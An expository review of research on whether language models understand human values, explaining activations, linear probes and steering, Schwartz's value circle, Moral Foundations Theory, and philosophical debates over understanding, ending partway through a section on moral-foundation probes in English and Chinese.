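# Testing whether language models understand human values: probing, steering and behavioural tests

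## How language models represent text, and how psychologists describe human values

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They write fluently about fairness, loyalty or courage, and researchers ask whether they grasp these concepts or have only learned which words tend to occur together. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story in which some children find a diary hidden in an attic and spend hours working out its faded writing. The word "curiosity" never appears, yet most readers would say at once that curiosity keeps the children at it.

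If researchers want to show that a model finds curiosity in the story too, asking it proves little, because the question suggests the answer and because words like "hidden" and "discovered" often appear near "curious" in ordinary prose. Researchers therefore use three kinds of test. In probing, they record the model's internal activity as it processes the story and look for a pattern they have already linked to curiosity in other texts. In steering, they push the activity towards or away from that pattern and check whether the model's answers change. In behavioural tests, they ask the model about particular cases, such as whether the children should have read somebody else's diary, without recording or changing its internal activity.

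Probing and steering need an account of what goes on inside a model. Every kind of test also needs a list of values to look for, which researchers mostly take from psychology.

### From text to activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, common words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the experiments, uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a fifty-token story becomes fifty vectors of that length.

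These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the list for "diary" can come to reflect that the diary was hidden and that children found it. The multi-layer perceptron works on each token's list separately. Each part computes a change and adds it to the list it received. The running total across layers is called the residual stream, and a token's list at one layer is called an activation.

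A token's list of numbers collects information from the tokens before it, so the list for a story's last token can reflect the whole story. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) records the residual stream at that last token. Zhang and colleagues record the multi-layer perceptron's output at every token and average the scores they get from it. The two papers therefore do not measure quite the same thing, even where both report on "activations".

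No single number among the 4,096 stands for curiosity. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction. A list of 4,096 numbers describes an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and arrows can point more or less the same way. If *v* is an arrow of length one along the supposed curiosity direction and *a* is an activation, the score

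*v · a* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*₄₀₉₆*a*₄₀₉₆

gives the distance that the activation extends along that direction. The diary story should score high and a paragraph about renewing a parking permit should score low.

A model must represent far more than 4,096 concepts, but at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Vastly more can be nearly perpendicular, and these interfere with each other only slightly. In this picture, known as superposition, an activation is the sum of many feature arrows at once. Zhang and colleagues build on this picture, but it is an idealisation. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts as only approximately linear directions, and a direction that responds to curiosity may also respond to children or attics.

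Sparse autoencoders are a way of taking such sums apart. Single neurons in a model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *b* is a constant, the *d*'s are directions from a learned dictionary much larger than the activation itself, and the *f*'s say how strongly each one is present. Training keeps almost all the *f*'s at zero, so that a handful of active features has to account for each activation. Nobody tells the network which features to learn; researchers find out afterwards by collecting the texts that activate each one most. Among the features that Yu and colleagues linked to care in one Llama model, some responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Another language model,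 GPT-5.1, wrote these descriptions and people checked them. A feature's label is thus somebody's reading of examples, and it can be too narrow or too generous.

The experiments distinguish between base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as if the page were an exam paper. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Developers of open models often release both versions, and Yu and colleagues examined seven such pairs, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Comparing the two versions shows where a representation comes from. If the base model already has a direction for fairness, for example, that direction did not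 come from the later training.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The most common list of values comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and at home. Attitudes are narrower because they concern a particular subject, such as rising prices. Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, what they need to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive.

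| Value | Central goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
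| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the values in the first and last rows are also neighbours. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Curiosity has no row because "curious" is one of the narrower items under self-direction, along with creativity and freedom. Zhang and colleagues list curiosity as a separate value, in a different set of ten that also includes patriotism, satiety and rest, so a whole value in one experiment may be only part of a value in another.

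The arrangement reflects what happens when people act on their values. Someone who pursues personal success often gains status, so achievement is next to power. The same pursuit can get in the way of helping others, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Stimulation is opposite tradition because seeking novelty weakens old customs. People can still hold opposed values, but they act on them in different ways and at different times, as Schwartz (2022) points out in *Understanding values*.

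The evidence comes from surveys that ask people how important each value is to them. Researchers then plot the values as points on a plane, placing values close together if their ratings rise and fall together. Schwartz reports that such analyses, covering 210 samples from 67 countries and 64,271 people, support the ten values, and that the circular order recurs across them. A refined version of the theory splits the ten values into nineteen. For example, it divides self-direction into self-direction in thought and self-direction in action. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the nineteen values on 9,590 people in China and found that the circular order broadly held, though some values were not in their predicted places. Abootorabi and colleagues use a version with twenty values, which adds objectivity as a form of universalism.

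Values that are close together on this circle have similar motives. Tradition and stimulation are far apart because few people give top priority to both. Language models learn from text, where the words for these values may not follow the same pattern as people's priorities. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore start from the view that a model won't necessarily arrange values in the same way, and that researchers have to test whether it does.

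### Moral foundations and the harm-based rival

Schwartz starts from people's goals in life, whereas Moral Foundations Theory, developed mainly by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, starts from their moral judgements. It holds that people judge right and wrong through several intuitive concerns, each with its own evolutionary origin. It traces care to the protection of children, fairness to the exchange of favours, loyalty to life in rival groups, authority to life in hierarchies, and sanctity (which many papers call purity) to the avoidance of contamination. The theory describes what people moralise, not whether they are right to do so.

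*Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* explains that care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they emphasise the well-being of individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called the binding foundations because they hold communities together. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) summarise earlier research which found that liberals put the individualizing foundations well ahead of the others, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly.

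A revision in 2023 split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that reward should follow merit. In people's survey answers, equality was grouped with care, as fairness had been, but proportionality was grouped with the binding foundations. This matters when comparing experiments, because Yu and colleagues use the five older foundations and Abootorabi and colleagues use the six newer ones. The theory also predicts less than Schwartz's, which arranges values in a circle with opposed pairs. It predicts only that foundations within a group resemble each other more than foundations across groups. Even the number of foundations is uncertain. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes the evidence for the five-part model as mixed, but accepts that harm, fairness and loyalty differ in important ways.

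Other psychologists think the foundations have a single basis. Schein and Gray (2018) open *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* with a sentence about a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who then cried. "Gished" is a made-up word, yet readers condemn the man. Schein and Gray conclude that readers respond to a template in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim, and that perceived harm of this kind drives moral judgement in general.

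Defenders of separate moral foundations point to wrongs with no evident victim, such as consensual incest, which many people condemn anyway. Schein and Gray reply that researchers assumed these acts were harmless, while participants see plenty of harm in them. On their view, loyalty and purity are varieties of value, much as genres are varieties of music, and don't each have a separate mental mechanism. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, apply the idea to cultural differences, arguing that people everywhere build perceptions of harm from intention, causation and suffering, but that culture shapes what they count as harm.

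The harm-based view is hard to test because it counts spiritual defilement and threats to social order as harm, and because it holds that judging an act wrong makes people see harm in it. Perceived harm and condemnation would then be correlated whichever came first. In line with the genre comparison, Schein and Gray also expect people to tell a breach of loyalty from a breach of purity, so a model that tells them apart does not refute the theory.

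### What the questionnaires ask

Each theory has its own questionnaire, and researchers now give both to models. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), built on Schwartz's theory, consists of portraits that each describe a person in a sentence or two, for example someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. For each portrait, respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The version that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, and the one that Wang and colleagues used has 57. Some people say that every portrait is like them, so researchers correct for each person's average answer. A person's corrected score for power, for example, shows how highly they rate it compared with the other values.

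The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has two parts, which *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* illustrates with sample items. Respondents first rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are when they judge right and wrong. They then agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". The scales were unreliable, and Musa and colleagues cite internal consistency (how closely answers to items on the same foundation agree) as low as 0.24 for loyalty, where 1 would be perfect. The successor, the MFQ-2, has 36 items on the six revised foundations and has performed better in several countries.

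Both instruments measure what a respondent cares about, not what the respondent understands. A monk may understand what power is and still answer "not like me at all" to an item about it. A model's answers are even harder to interpret, because it is unclear what "like me" refers to when a program fills in the form. Schwartz worried that people might claim values they don't act on, and addressed this with studies that link questionnaire scores to voting, choice of occupation and other behaviour. Those studies are about people, so researchers would have to establish the link separately for models. Yu and colleagues use the questionnaires more modestly, to check whether a model's answers change when they steer it along a moral direction.

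### Earlier work

Researchers first ran tests of this kind on smaller models. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday right and wrong, and researchers could use it to score a model by how well it predicted people's judgements. The models of the time succeeded only partly and did worse on the harder examples. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues studied the vectors inside models of the BERT type, an earlier design that turns a whole sentence into a vector and does not write long replies. They gave the models short phrases about acts that people approve of or condemn, and found the main axis along which the resulting vectors differed. An act's position on that axis roughly matched people's ratings of it, and they called the axis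 a moral direction. Because a single axis only ranks acts from bad to good, researchers need a separate direction for each value to distinguish a betrayal from an injustice.

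## What it could mean for a model to understand a value

Suppose two pupils write equally good essays, and their teacher gives a higher mark to the one whose father sits on the school board. Most readers see that this is unfair, although the story never uses the word. "The model understands fairness" could mean at least five things, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What "understands fairness" may mean | In the case of the two essays | Tests that bear on it |
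|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a text involves fairness | Responding to "the marking was unfair" but not to a recipe | Probing with texts that name the value |
| Telling fairness from other values | Placing the case under fairness, not care or loyalty | Probing with texts about other values for contrast |
| Recognising cases that never name it | Responding to the bare story | Probing and behavioural tests on new cases without value words |
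| Reaching verdicts because of what makes something unfair | Condemning the marks because the essays were equally good | Steering, and behavioural tests that change one feature at a time |
| Being moved by fairness | Giving both pupils the same mark when the model itself does the marking | Tests of conduct, especially where fairness has a cost |

A feature that is active when a value comes up may not distinguish that value from related concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this with a feature that other researchers found inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, but a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have been active too. The researchers therefore checked that it was also specific, meaning that it was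 most strongly active only when this particular bridge came up. A fairness direction needs the same check. If researchers compare stories about unfair marking only with recipes and weather reports, the direction they find may represent wrongdoing in general, or schools.

The bridge feature also responded to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. Recognising unfairness is harder, because a biased mark, a rigged lottery and a man who jumps the queue don't look alike and are described in different words.

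A model can recognise the unfairness but condemn the higher mark for another reason, perhaps because stories about school boards tend to end in scandal. Researchers can check this by editing the story. If the board member's child wrote the better essay, the model should accept the higher mark, whereas moving the story from Monday to Tuesday should not change its verdict. Researchers can also steer the model's activations. If the verdict depends on the model's fairness direction, weakening that direction should make the model condemn the mark less strongly.

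The order in the table is only rough, because a person can have a strong form of understanding without a weaker one. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) retells Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and sees the blatant cases, but often misses the subtle ones even when the women around him point them out. Peter is moved by a value but often fails to recognise when it is at stake. A model that reliably refuses whatever its user calls unfair could be in a similar position.

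### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, in a 2026 *Nature* paper, distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence corresponds to the table's fourth row and doesn't require the model to care about anything.

UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine that interviewed co-author Joshua May, gives an example of which details are relevant when judging a lie. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party. A competent judge takes that purpose into account and ignores whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday, which makes no difference.

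*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show how much performance can differ from competence. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller (8 divided by ½ is 16), so nobody would credit it with mathematical skill. For much the same reason, perfectly predicting people's moral verdicts would not show that a model has moral competence, yet the model would get full marks on a test that uses human labels as its answer key.

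The distinction matters mainly for predicting what a model will do outside the test. A pupil who solves twenty equations will probably solve the next one, because it takes the same skill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we often explain people's performance by their competence in this way, and warns that a model's outputs can look reasoned even when the mechanism behind them doesn't support that reading. In that case, twenty good verdicts from a model are weaker evidence about its next verdict than the pupil's twenty solutions are about the next equation.

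Researchers use "competence" for different things. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act according to moral principles, and break it down into noticing the relevant features, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgement and seeing when information is missing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists similar abilities but calls these abilities moral reasoning, and leaves open how such performance relates to genuine competence.

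In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) rely on almost no standard of right answers. They require verdicts to stay the same when only the wording changes, to be predictable from one run to the next, and not to swing back and forth as the stakes rise. Because a program that always refused to act would meet these requirements, they add cases in which everyone affected prefers the same option and every authority permits it, so a competent agent has to choose it. A teacher who consistently favoured board members' children could still do well on much of this. Libert and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their conditions a floor that a system must reach before anyone asks whether its values are good.

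### Moral understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers had worked on a related question before language models existed: what does someone lack who knows that an act is wrong only because somebody told them? Hills's answer is moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. In Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, one example is a rise in sales tax that makes poorer people pay a higher rate than richer people. Someone who understands why the rise is unjust judges that it is unjust and that the burden on the poor is the reason. They can also, to some extent:

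1. follow another person's explanation of why it is unjust;
2. explain this in their own words;
3. conclude that the rise is unjust from the information about the burden;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a flat fee for using a court;
5. give the right explanation when told that the rise is unjust;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

The similar case makes this more than a memory test, since anyone could learn one explanation of one tax by heart.

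Hills contrasts understanding with trust in pure moral testimony, her term for a moral verdict given without reasons. It is sensible to check an expert's credentials and believe her about how much a tax will raise. But if she says the tax is wrong, many people feel they should ask why and make up their own minds. Hills also imagines that a seriously ill friend asks you to help her die, and you simply do what a trusted priest tells you. On her view, you may well know what is right, but only the priest has responded to the reasons why it is right.

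A language model learns from other people's words, which include arguments, explanations and disputes as well as verdicts. Hills's worry about the person who asks the priest concerns only bare verdicts, and she accepts that moral education has to start with some trust. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. Learning from words therefore doesn't rule out understanding on this account, though a model trained only on acts labelled "right" and "wrong" would have a much poorer basis for it.

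All six abilities show up in conversation, so behavioural tests can check for them. But Hills distinguishes having the abilities from exercising them, which means using them to reach the judgement. A model might reach its judgement some other way and then compose a good explanation, and the transcript would look the same as if it had used the abilities. Probing and steering could help because they can provide evidence about how the model reached its judgement.

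Many philosophers, as Hills reports, disagree with her and think that understanding why something is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong. A different objection concerns people who get the answer wrong. Hills holds that nobody can understand why an act is right if it isn't right, so any test of understanding must start with correct verdicts. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes Anna, a journalist who decides to lie to her family about a dangerous trip. Suppose that she should have told them the truth, but counted the lie as a reason against her plan and her parents' fear as a reason for it. Dishaw thinks this shows partial moral understanding. If he is right, a test that scores only final verdicts will miss some understanding.

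### The lookup table, the anthropologist and the judge

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation without any intelligence. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a huge team of programmers could list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the people who wrote the list.

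A moral version of the machine would contain a perfect verdict and explanation for every dilemma that fits on a page. It would display all six of Hills's abilities, and its moral performance would be flawless. But it would have no moral competence, because it would find each answer by looking up a line, and considerations about fairness would play no part in that process.

One objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligence", since we normally judge it by what people can do. Block answers with the example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method we stop admiring his chess, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already takes some account of method. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than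 its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) rejects Block's approach altogether. It defines understanding a subject as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily, so a complete table of answers would count as understanding ethics.

No real model could be a complete lookup table. A dilemma of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ forms. Most are gibberish, but the rest would still far outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A model with a few billion parameters has to compress what it learns. It could still be a partial table that has memorised the famous dilemmas and handles others haphazardly, so researchers need to test it on cases it cannot have read. Block's objection also doesn't apply to every machine, since he allows that one with general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving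 would have an intelligence of its own.

The anthropologist has spent two years among hunters who believe that whoever kills an animal must give away the best cut. She can say who has broken the rule and why, and can settle a case the hunters have never met, such as an animal hit by a car. At home she eats her own steak without guilt. She bases her verdicts on the right features, but they are verdicts about what the hunters' rule requires. On Hills's definition, she doesn't understand why keeping the best cut is wrong, because she doesn't think it is wrong.

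A language model might represent "people would call this unfair" rather than "this is unfair". The two representations give the same answers wherever people's judgements are sound. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which most people are mistaken, and they need a way to know that those people are mistaken.

Even someone who accepts a moral verdict may not act on it. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price steeply. He agrees that this would be wrong and can explain why, but doesn't see that as a reason not to do it. In a second version, the manager concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, then gives in to the temptation of profit. Dishaw says that the second manager's only failing is weakness of will, whereas the first also fails to understand how wrongness bears on what to do. Since both managers raise the price, their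 actions alone don't show this difference. If a model calls a plan unfair and then carries it out, researchers therefore need to find out whether it had concluded that it shouldn't.

Finally, a housing court judge who dislikes landlords and always finds for the tenant could still reach only correct verdicts one winter, if every landlord who came before her had broken the law. Her written opinions could even cite the right statutes. Nobody reviewing her cases would notice anything wrong until she heard one in which the landlord was in the right. Tests of models can miss the same kind of fault, because a feature that makes an act unfair often occurs together with others that don't. Competence tests have to separate these features. Kant's two shopkeepers, whom Hills also discusses, illustrate a different fault. Both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. The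 selfish shopkeeper may judge fairness perfectly well, but his motive is at fault.

### The argument that models only imitate moral talk

Many people who doubt that language models understand anything say the models only imitate people who do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding the language. Stevan Harnad later compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words.

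Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this reasoning to language models. Their example, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, restates for teaching, is a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on land. It learns the patterns in their signals so well that it can send convincing replies, but it has never seen anything that the two of them talk about. Applied to morality, the argument goes like this:

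1. A language model learns from text alone, so it has access only to the form of language: which words occur, and in what order.
2. Words have meaning through their connection to things outside language, such as actual people who got less than they were due.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from form alone.
4. Anyone who uses moral words correctly without knowing what they mean is imitating moral talk.

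It follows that the model imitates moral talk.

Some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, learn from text alone, while others, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, also take images. This difference may matter less for values than for coconuts, because a photograph cannot show unfairness as such. If models are missing something, it is more likely the experience of being cheated or of having something to lose. Hills allows that some people lack experiences that are essential to good moral judgement.

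Critics have mostly disputed the claim about what can be learned from form. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) supposes that the octopus has also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and followed the world's web traffic for twenty years, and finds no reason in principle why it couldn't come to understand language much as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues from evidence that researchers can map representations learned from words onto representations learned from images. If so, text carries a good deal of the world's structure. Similarly, if a model's value directions had the same arrangement as human priorities on Schwartz's circle, that would show that text can transmit the structure of values. A defender of the octopus argument could reply that representations may have the right structure and still not be connected to anything in the world.

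How much behavioural tests count against the octopus argument depends on the version. As Guerzhoy describes it, Bender and Koller expected the octopus to stop replying convincingly once the questions became complicated enough, so a model's success on hard new cases is evidence against their version. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) sets out a stronger version, in which the octopus replies sensibly in every situation but its signals still mean nothing except to the humans who read them. No test score could refute this version, because it is a thesis about what meaning is, which people accept or reject on philosophical grounds.

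Beckmann and Queloz discuss another argument for the same conclusion, one that doesn't depend on whether the model has contact with the world. Developers train a model only to predict the next token, the argument goes, and shallow statistics about which words follow which are enough to explain its success. The simplest explanation is that the model contains nothing else, which would make it something like a flexible version of Block's machine. Unlike the octopus argument, this one includes a claim about what happens inside the model, which researchers can examine.

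### The reply from internal structure

Beckmann and Queloz reply by combining discoveries about the insides of models with a theory of understanding. For fairness, their reasoning would run as follows:

1. To understand a concept is, at a basic level, to connect its many manifestations through a single representation.
2. The model has an internal feature that responds to unfairness in differently worded cases and doesn't respond in the same way to other wrongs.
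3. This feature helps to produce what the model says about unfairness.
4. A system that works like this does not rely on surface patterns of words alone.

The model would then have a working counterpart of the concept of fairness.

Probing gives evidence about whether the feature exists. This evidence supports the reply most when the probe succeeds on stories without value words and distinguishes unfairness from cruelty, and least when the test texts resemble the training texts. Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise a doubt that remains even with a very good probe, which is that any system that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with what the text is about, and these quantities needn't represent anything.

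They therefore require the feature to have a causal role, which steering can help test. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a large increase shows that the feature can affect the model's answers. The evidence that fairness features shape ordinary verdicts would be stronger if slightly changing those features, or removing them, altered verdicts about fairness but not other verdicts.

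Behavioural tests provide evidence about whether shallow statistics are enough to explain a model's verdicts. If a verdict stays the same when the question is reworded but changes when a relevant fact changes, it is hard to explain by surface patterns. A verdict that changes with the wording alone supports the shallow explanation, at least for that question.

No experiment can establish the opening premise that connecting manifestations in this way amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the findings undermine the imitation view only when combined with a theory of understanding. Someone who holds that meaning requires contact with the world will reject their theory and keep the octopus argument. The reply is much stronger against the claim that models rely only on shallow statistics, and it succeeds there if the feature exists and plays its supposed causal role. Neither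 outcome settles whether fairness motivates the model.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers a narrower hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", that instruction-tuned models pick up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning in their later training without the development that underlies such reasoning in people. This could be true even of a model with a good fairness feature. If the hypothesis is right, base models should show much less of this rhetoric. Comparing a model's explanations with its choices, and with the activations that lead to those choices, could show whether the explanations reflect how it decides.

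Beckmann and Queloz also expect the same model to use both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. It might use a general fairness feature to condemn the teacher's marks but answer a famous textbook dilemma from memory, in which case only the second answer would be imitation.

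## Reading values from activations with linear probes

If a model represents fairness in one consistent way, researchers have to find that representation among thousands of activations that also reflect a text's topic, tone and grammar. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict one property from the activations. Probes need few examples and little computing power, but they can succeed for reasons unrelated to the value being studied.

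### From contrasting texts to a direction

Researchers start with two sets of texts, one that involves the value and one that doesn't, and match them as closely as they can in other respects. A pair for fairness might be "The teacher gave the top mark to her friend's lazy son" and "The teacher gave the old book to her friend's lazy son".

The comparison texts determine what the direction can mean. Comparing unfair treatment with neutral events gives a direction that runs from neutral to unfair, while comparing it with fair treatment gives one that runs from fair to unfair.

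The researchers then run every text through the model and save the activations at each layer, using either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. The simplest way to get a direction from these vectors is the difference of means. If *n* texts that involve the value have activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and *m* other texts have activations *b*₁ to *b*ₘ, the direction is

*d* = (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)/*n* − (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₘ)/*m*

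A new activation *x* then gets the score

*s* = *d* · (*x* − *c*)

where *c* is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score puts the new text on the side of the value.

Logistic regression, the main alternative, turns a score into a probability that the text involves the value:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w · x* + *k*))

Training adjusts the direction *w* and the constant *k* to lower the total penalty, which adds −log *p* for each text that involves the value and −log(1 − *p*) for each text that doesn't. For an unfair story, the penalty is 0.01 if the probe gives a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The difference of means depends only on the two averages, but texts near the boundary have the most influence on logistic regression, so the two methods can produce different directions from the same texts.

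Researchers test the direction on texts that were not used to fit it. When they have few texts, they often use five-fold cross-validation. They split the texts into five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They do this for every layer and usually report the layer with the highest accuracy. This slightly overstates the accuracy, because the best of 32 layers scores highest partly by chance. Testing the chosen layer on a further set of unused texts would correct for this.

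### An example in two dimensions

A hypothetical model has activations with only two numbers. The first rises with unfairness and the second with emotion, but the researchers studying the model don't know this. They collect three texts about unfair treatment and three about other things. The table gives the activations for two such sets of six texts.

| Collection | Unfair treatment | Other texts |
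|---|---|---|
| Emotion varies in both sets | (4, 1), (5, 3), (3, 2) | (1, 1), (0, 3), (2, 2) |
| Only the unfair texts are emotional | (4, 5), (5, 4), (3, 3) | (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 0) |

In the collection where emotion varies in both sets, the averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2). The direction is *d* = (3, 0), the midpoint is (2.5, 2), and the score is

*s* = 3*x*₁ − 7.5

The unfair texts score 4.5, 7.5 and 1.5, and the others score −4.5, −7.5 and −1.5. Emotion doesn't affect the score because it was equally common in both groups. A dry audit of unequal pay, with the activation (4, 0), scores 4.5, so the probe correctly marks it as unfair. A sad story about a dog that died of old age, with the activation (1, 5), scores −4.5.

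In the other collection the averages are (4, 4) and (1, 1), which gives *d* = (3, 3) and

*s* = 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 15

This probe also classifies all six of its texts correctly, with scores of 12, 12 and 3 for one class and −6, −6 and −15 for the other. It would do equally well on held-out texts of the same kind. But the audit now scores −3 and the dog story scores 3, so the probe gets both wrong.

The researchers couldn't have detected the problem from the second collection, because a probe that used only the first number would sort the six texts perfectly, and so would one that used only the second. Logistic regression doesn't help, because the data are symmetrical and it also gives both numbers equal weight. Adding a thousand more emotional stories about unfairness wouldn't solve the problem either. The researchers need calm texts about unfairness and emotional texts about something else.

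If they already know the direction of emotion, they can also remove it. For a direction *u* of length one, the formula is

*d*′ = *d* − (*d · u*)*u*

With *u* = (0, 1), subtracting the component along *u* turns (3, 3) into (3, 0), the right answer. But if the emotion direction were estimated from texts in which emotion and unfairness again went together, *u* would point along (1, 1), and the subtraction would leave (0, 0).

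### Wellbeing in embeddings

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an early study of this kind published by the research organisation FAR AI, looked for wellbeing in language models' embeddings. It used the part of the ETHICS dataset that contains pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, somebody buys a toothbrush with soft bristles in the first situation and one that hurts their gums in the second.

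The study used embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, from fourteen language models. It looked for a direction representing pleasantness with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. It used human labels only to decide which end of that direction was pleasant. The more successful version put both situations into one prompt, made a second prompt with their order reversed, and subtracted one embedding from the other. The subtraction cancels much of what the two situations share.

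For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction picked the more pleasant situation in 73.7% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, trained on the labelled ETHICS examples, reached 74.6%. When Freire and colleagues embedded the situations separately, the best result was 68.4%. The 73.7% was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, and a prompt that helped one model could hurt another.

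In the online discussion of the study, a critic objected that the ETHICS dataset has little to do with human values because its answers follow simplistic moral theories. The critic argued that a model might match those answers much as it might predict how long people will watch Netflix. The objection is right about the scope of the result, since people also value honesty when the truth hurts, and a direction for pleasantness would rank a comforting lie above a painful truth. The study did show that a model can learn a distinction close to a human judgement without training on labels for it.

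### Moral foundations in English and Chinese

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, looked for finer distinctions. They divided each of the five older moral foundations into a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, and trained a probe to sort sentences into the resulting ten categories. A probe of this kind has one direction *w* and one constant *k* per category, and gives category *j* the probability

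*p*ⱼ = e^(*w*ⱼ · *x* + *k*ⱼ) / (e^(*w*₁ · *x* + *k*₁) + … + e^(*w*₁₀ · *x* + *k*₁₀))

Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, words from English and Chinese dictionaries of moral vocabulary and asked it for pairs of sentences with a shared opening, similar grammar and similar length. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the narrator expresses compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. The model produced 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences, which people did not check on a large scale.

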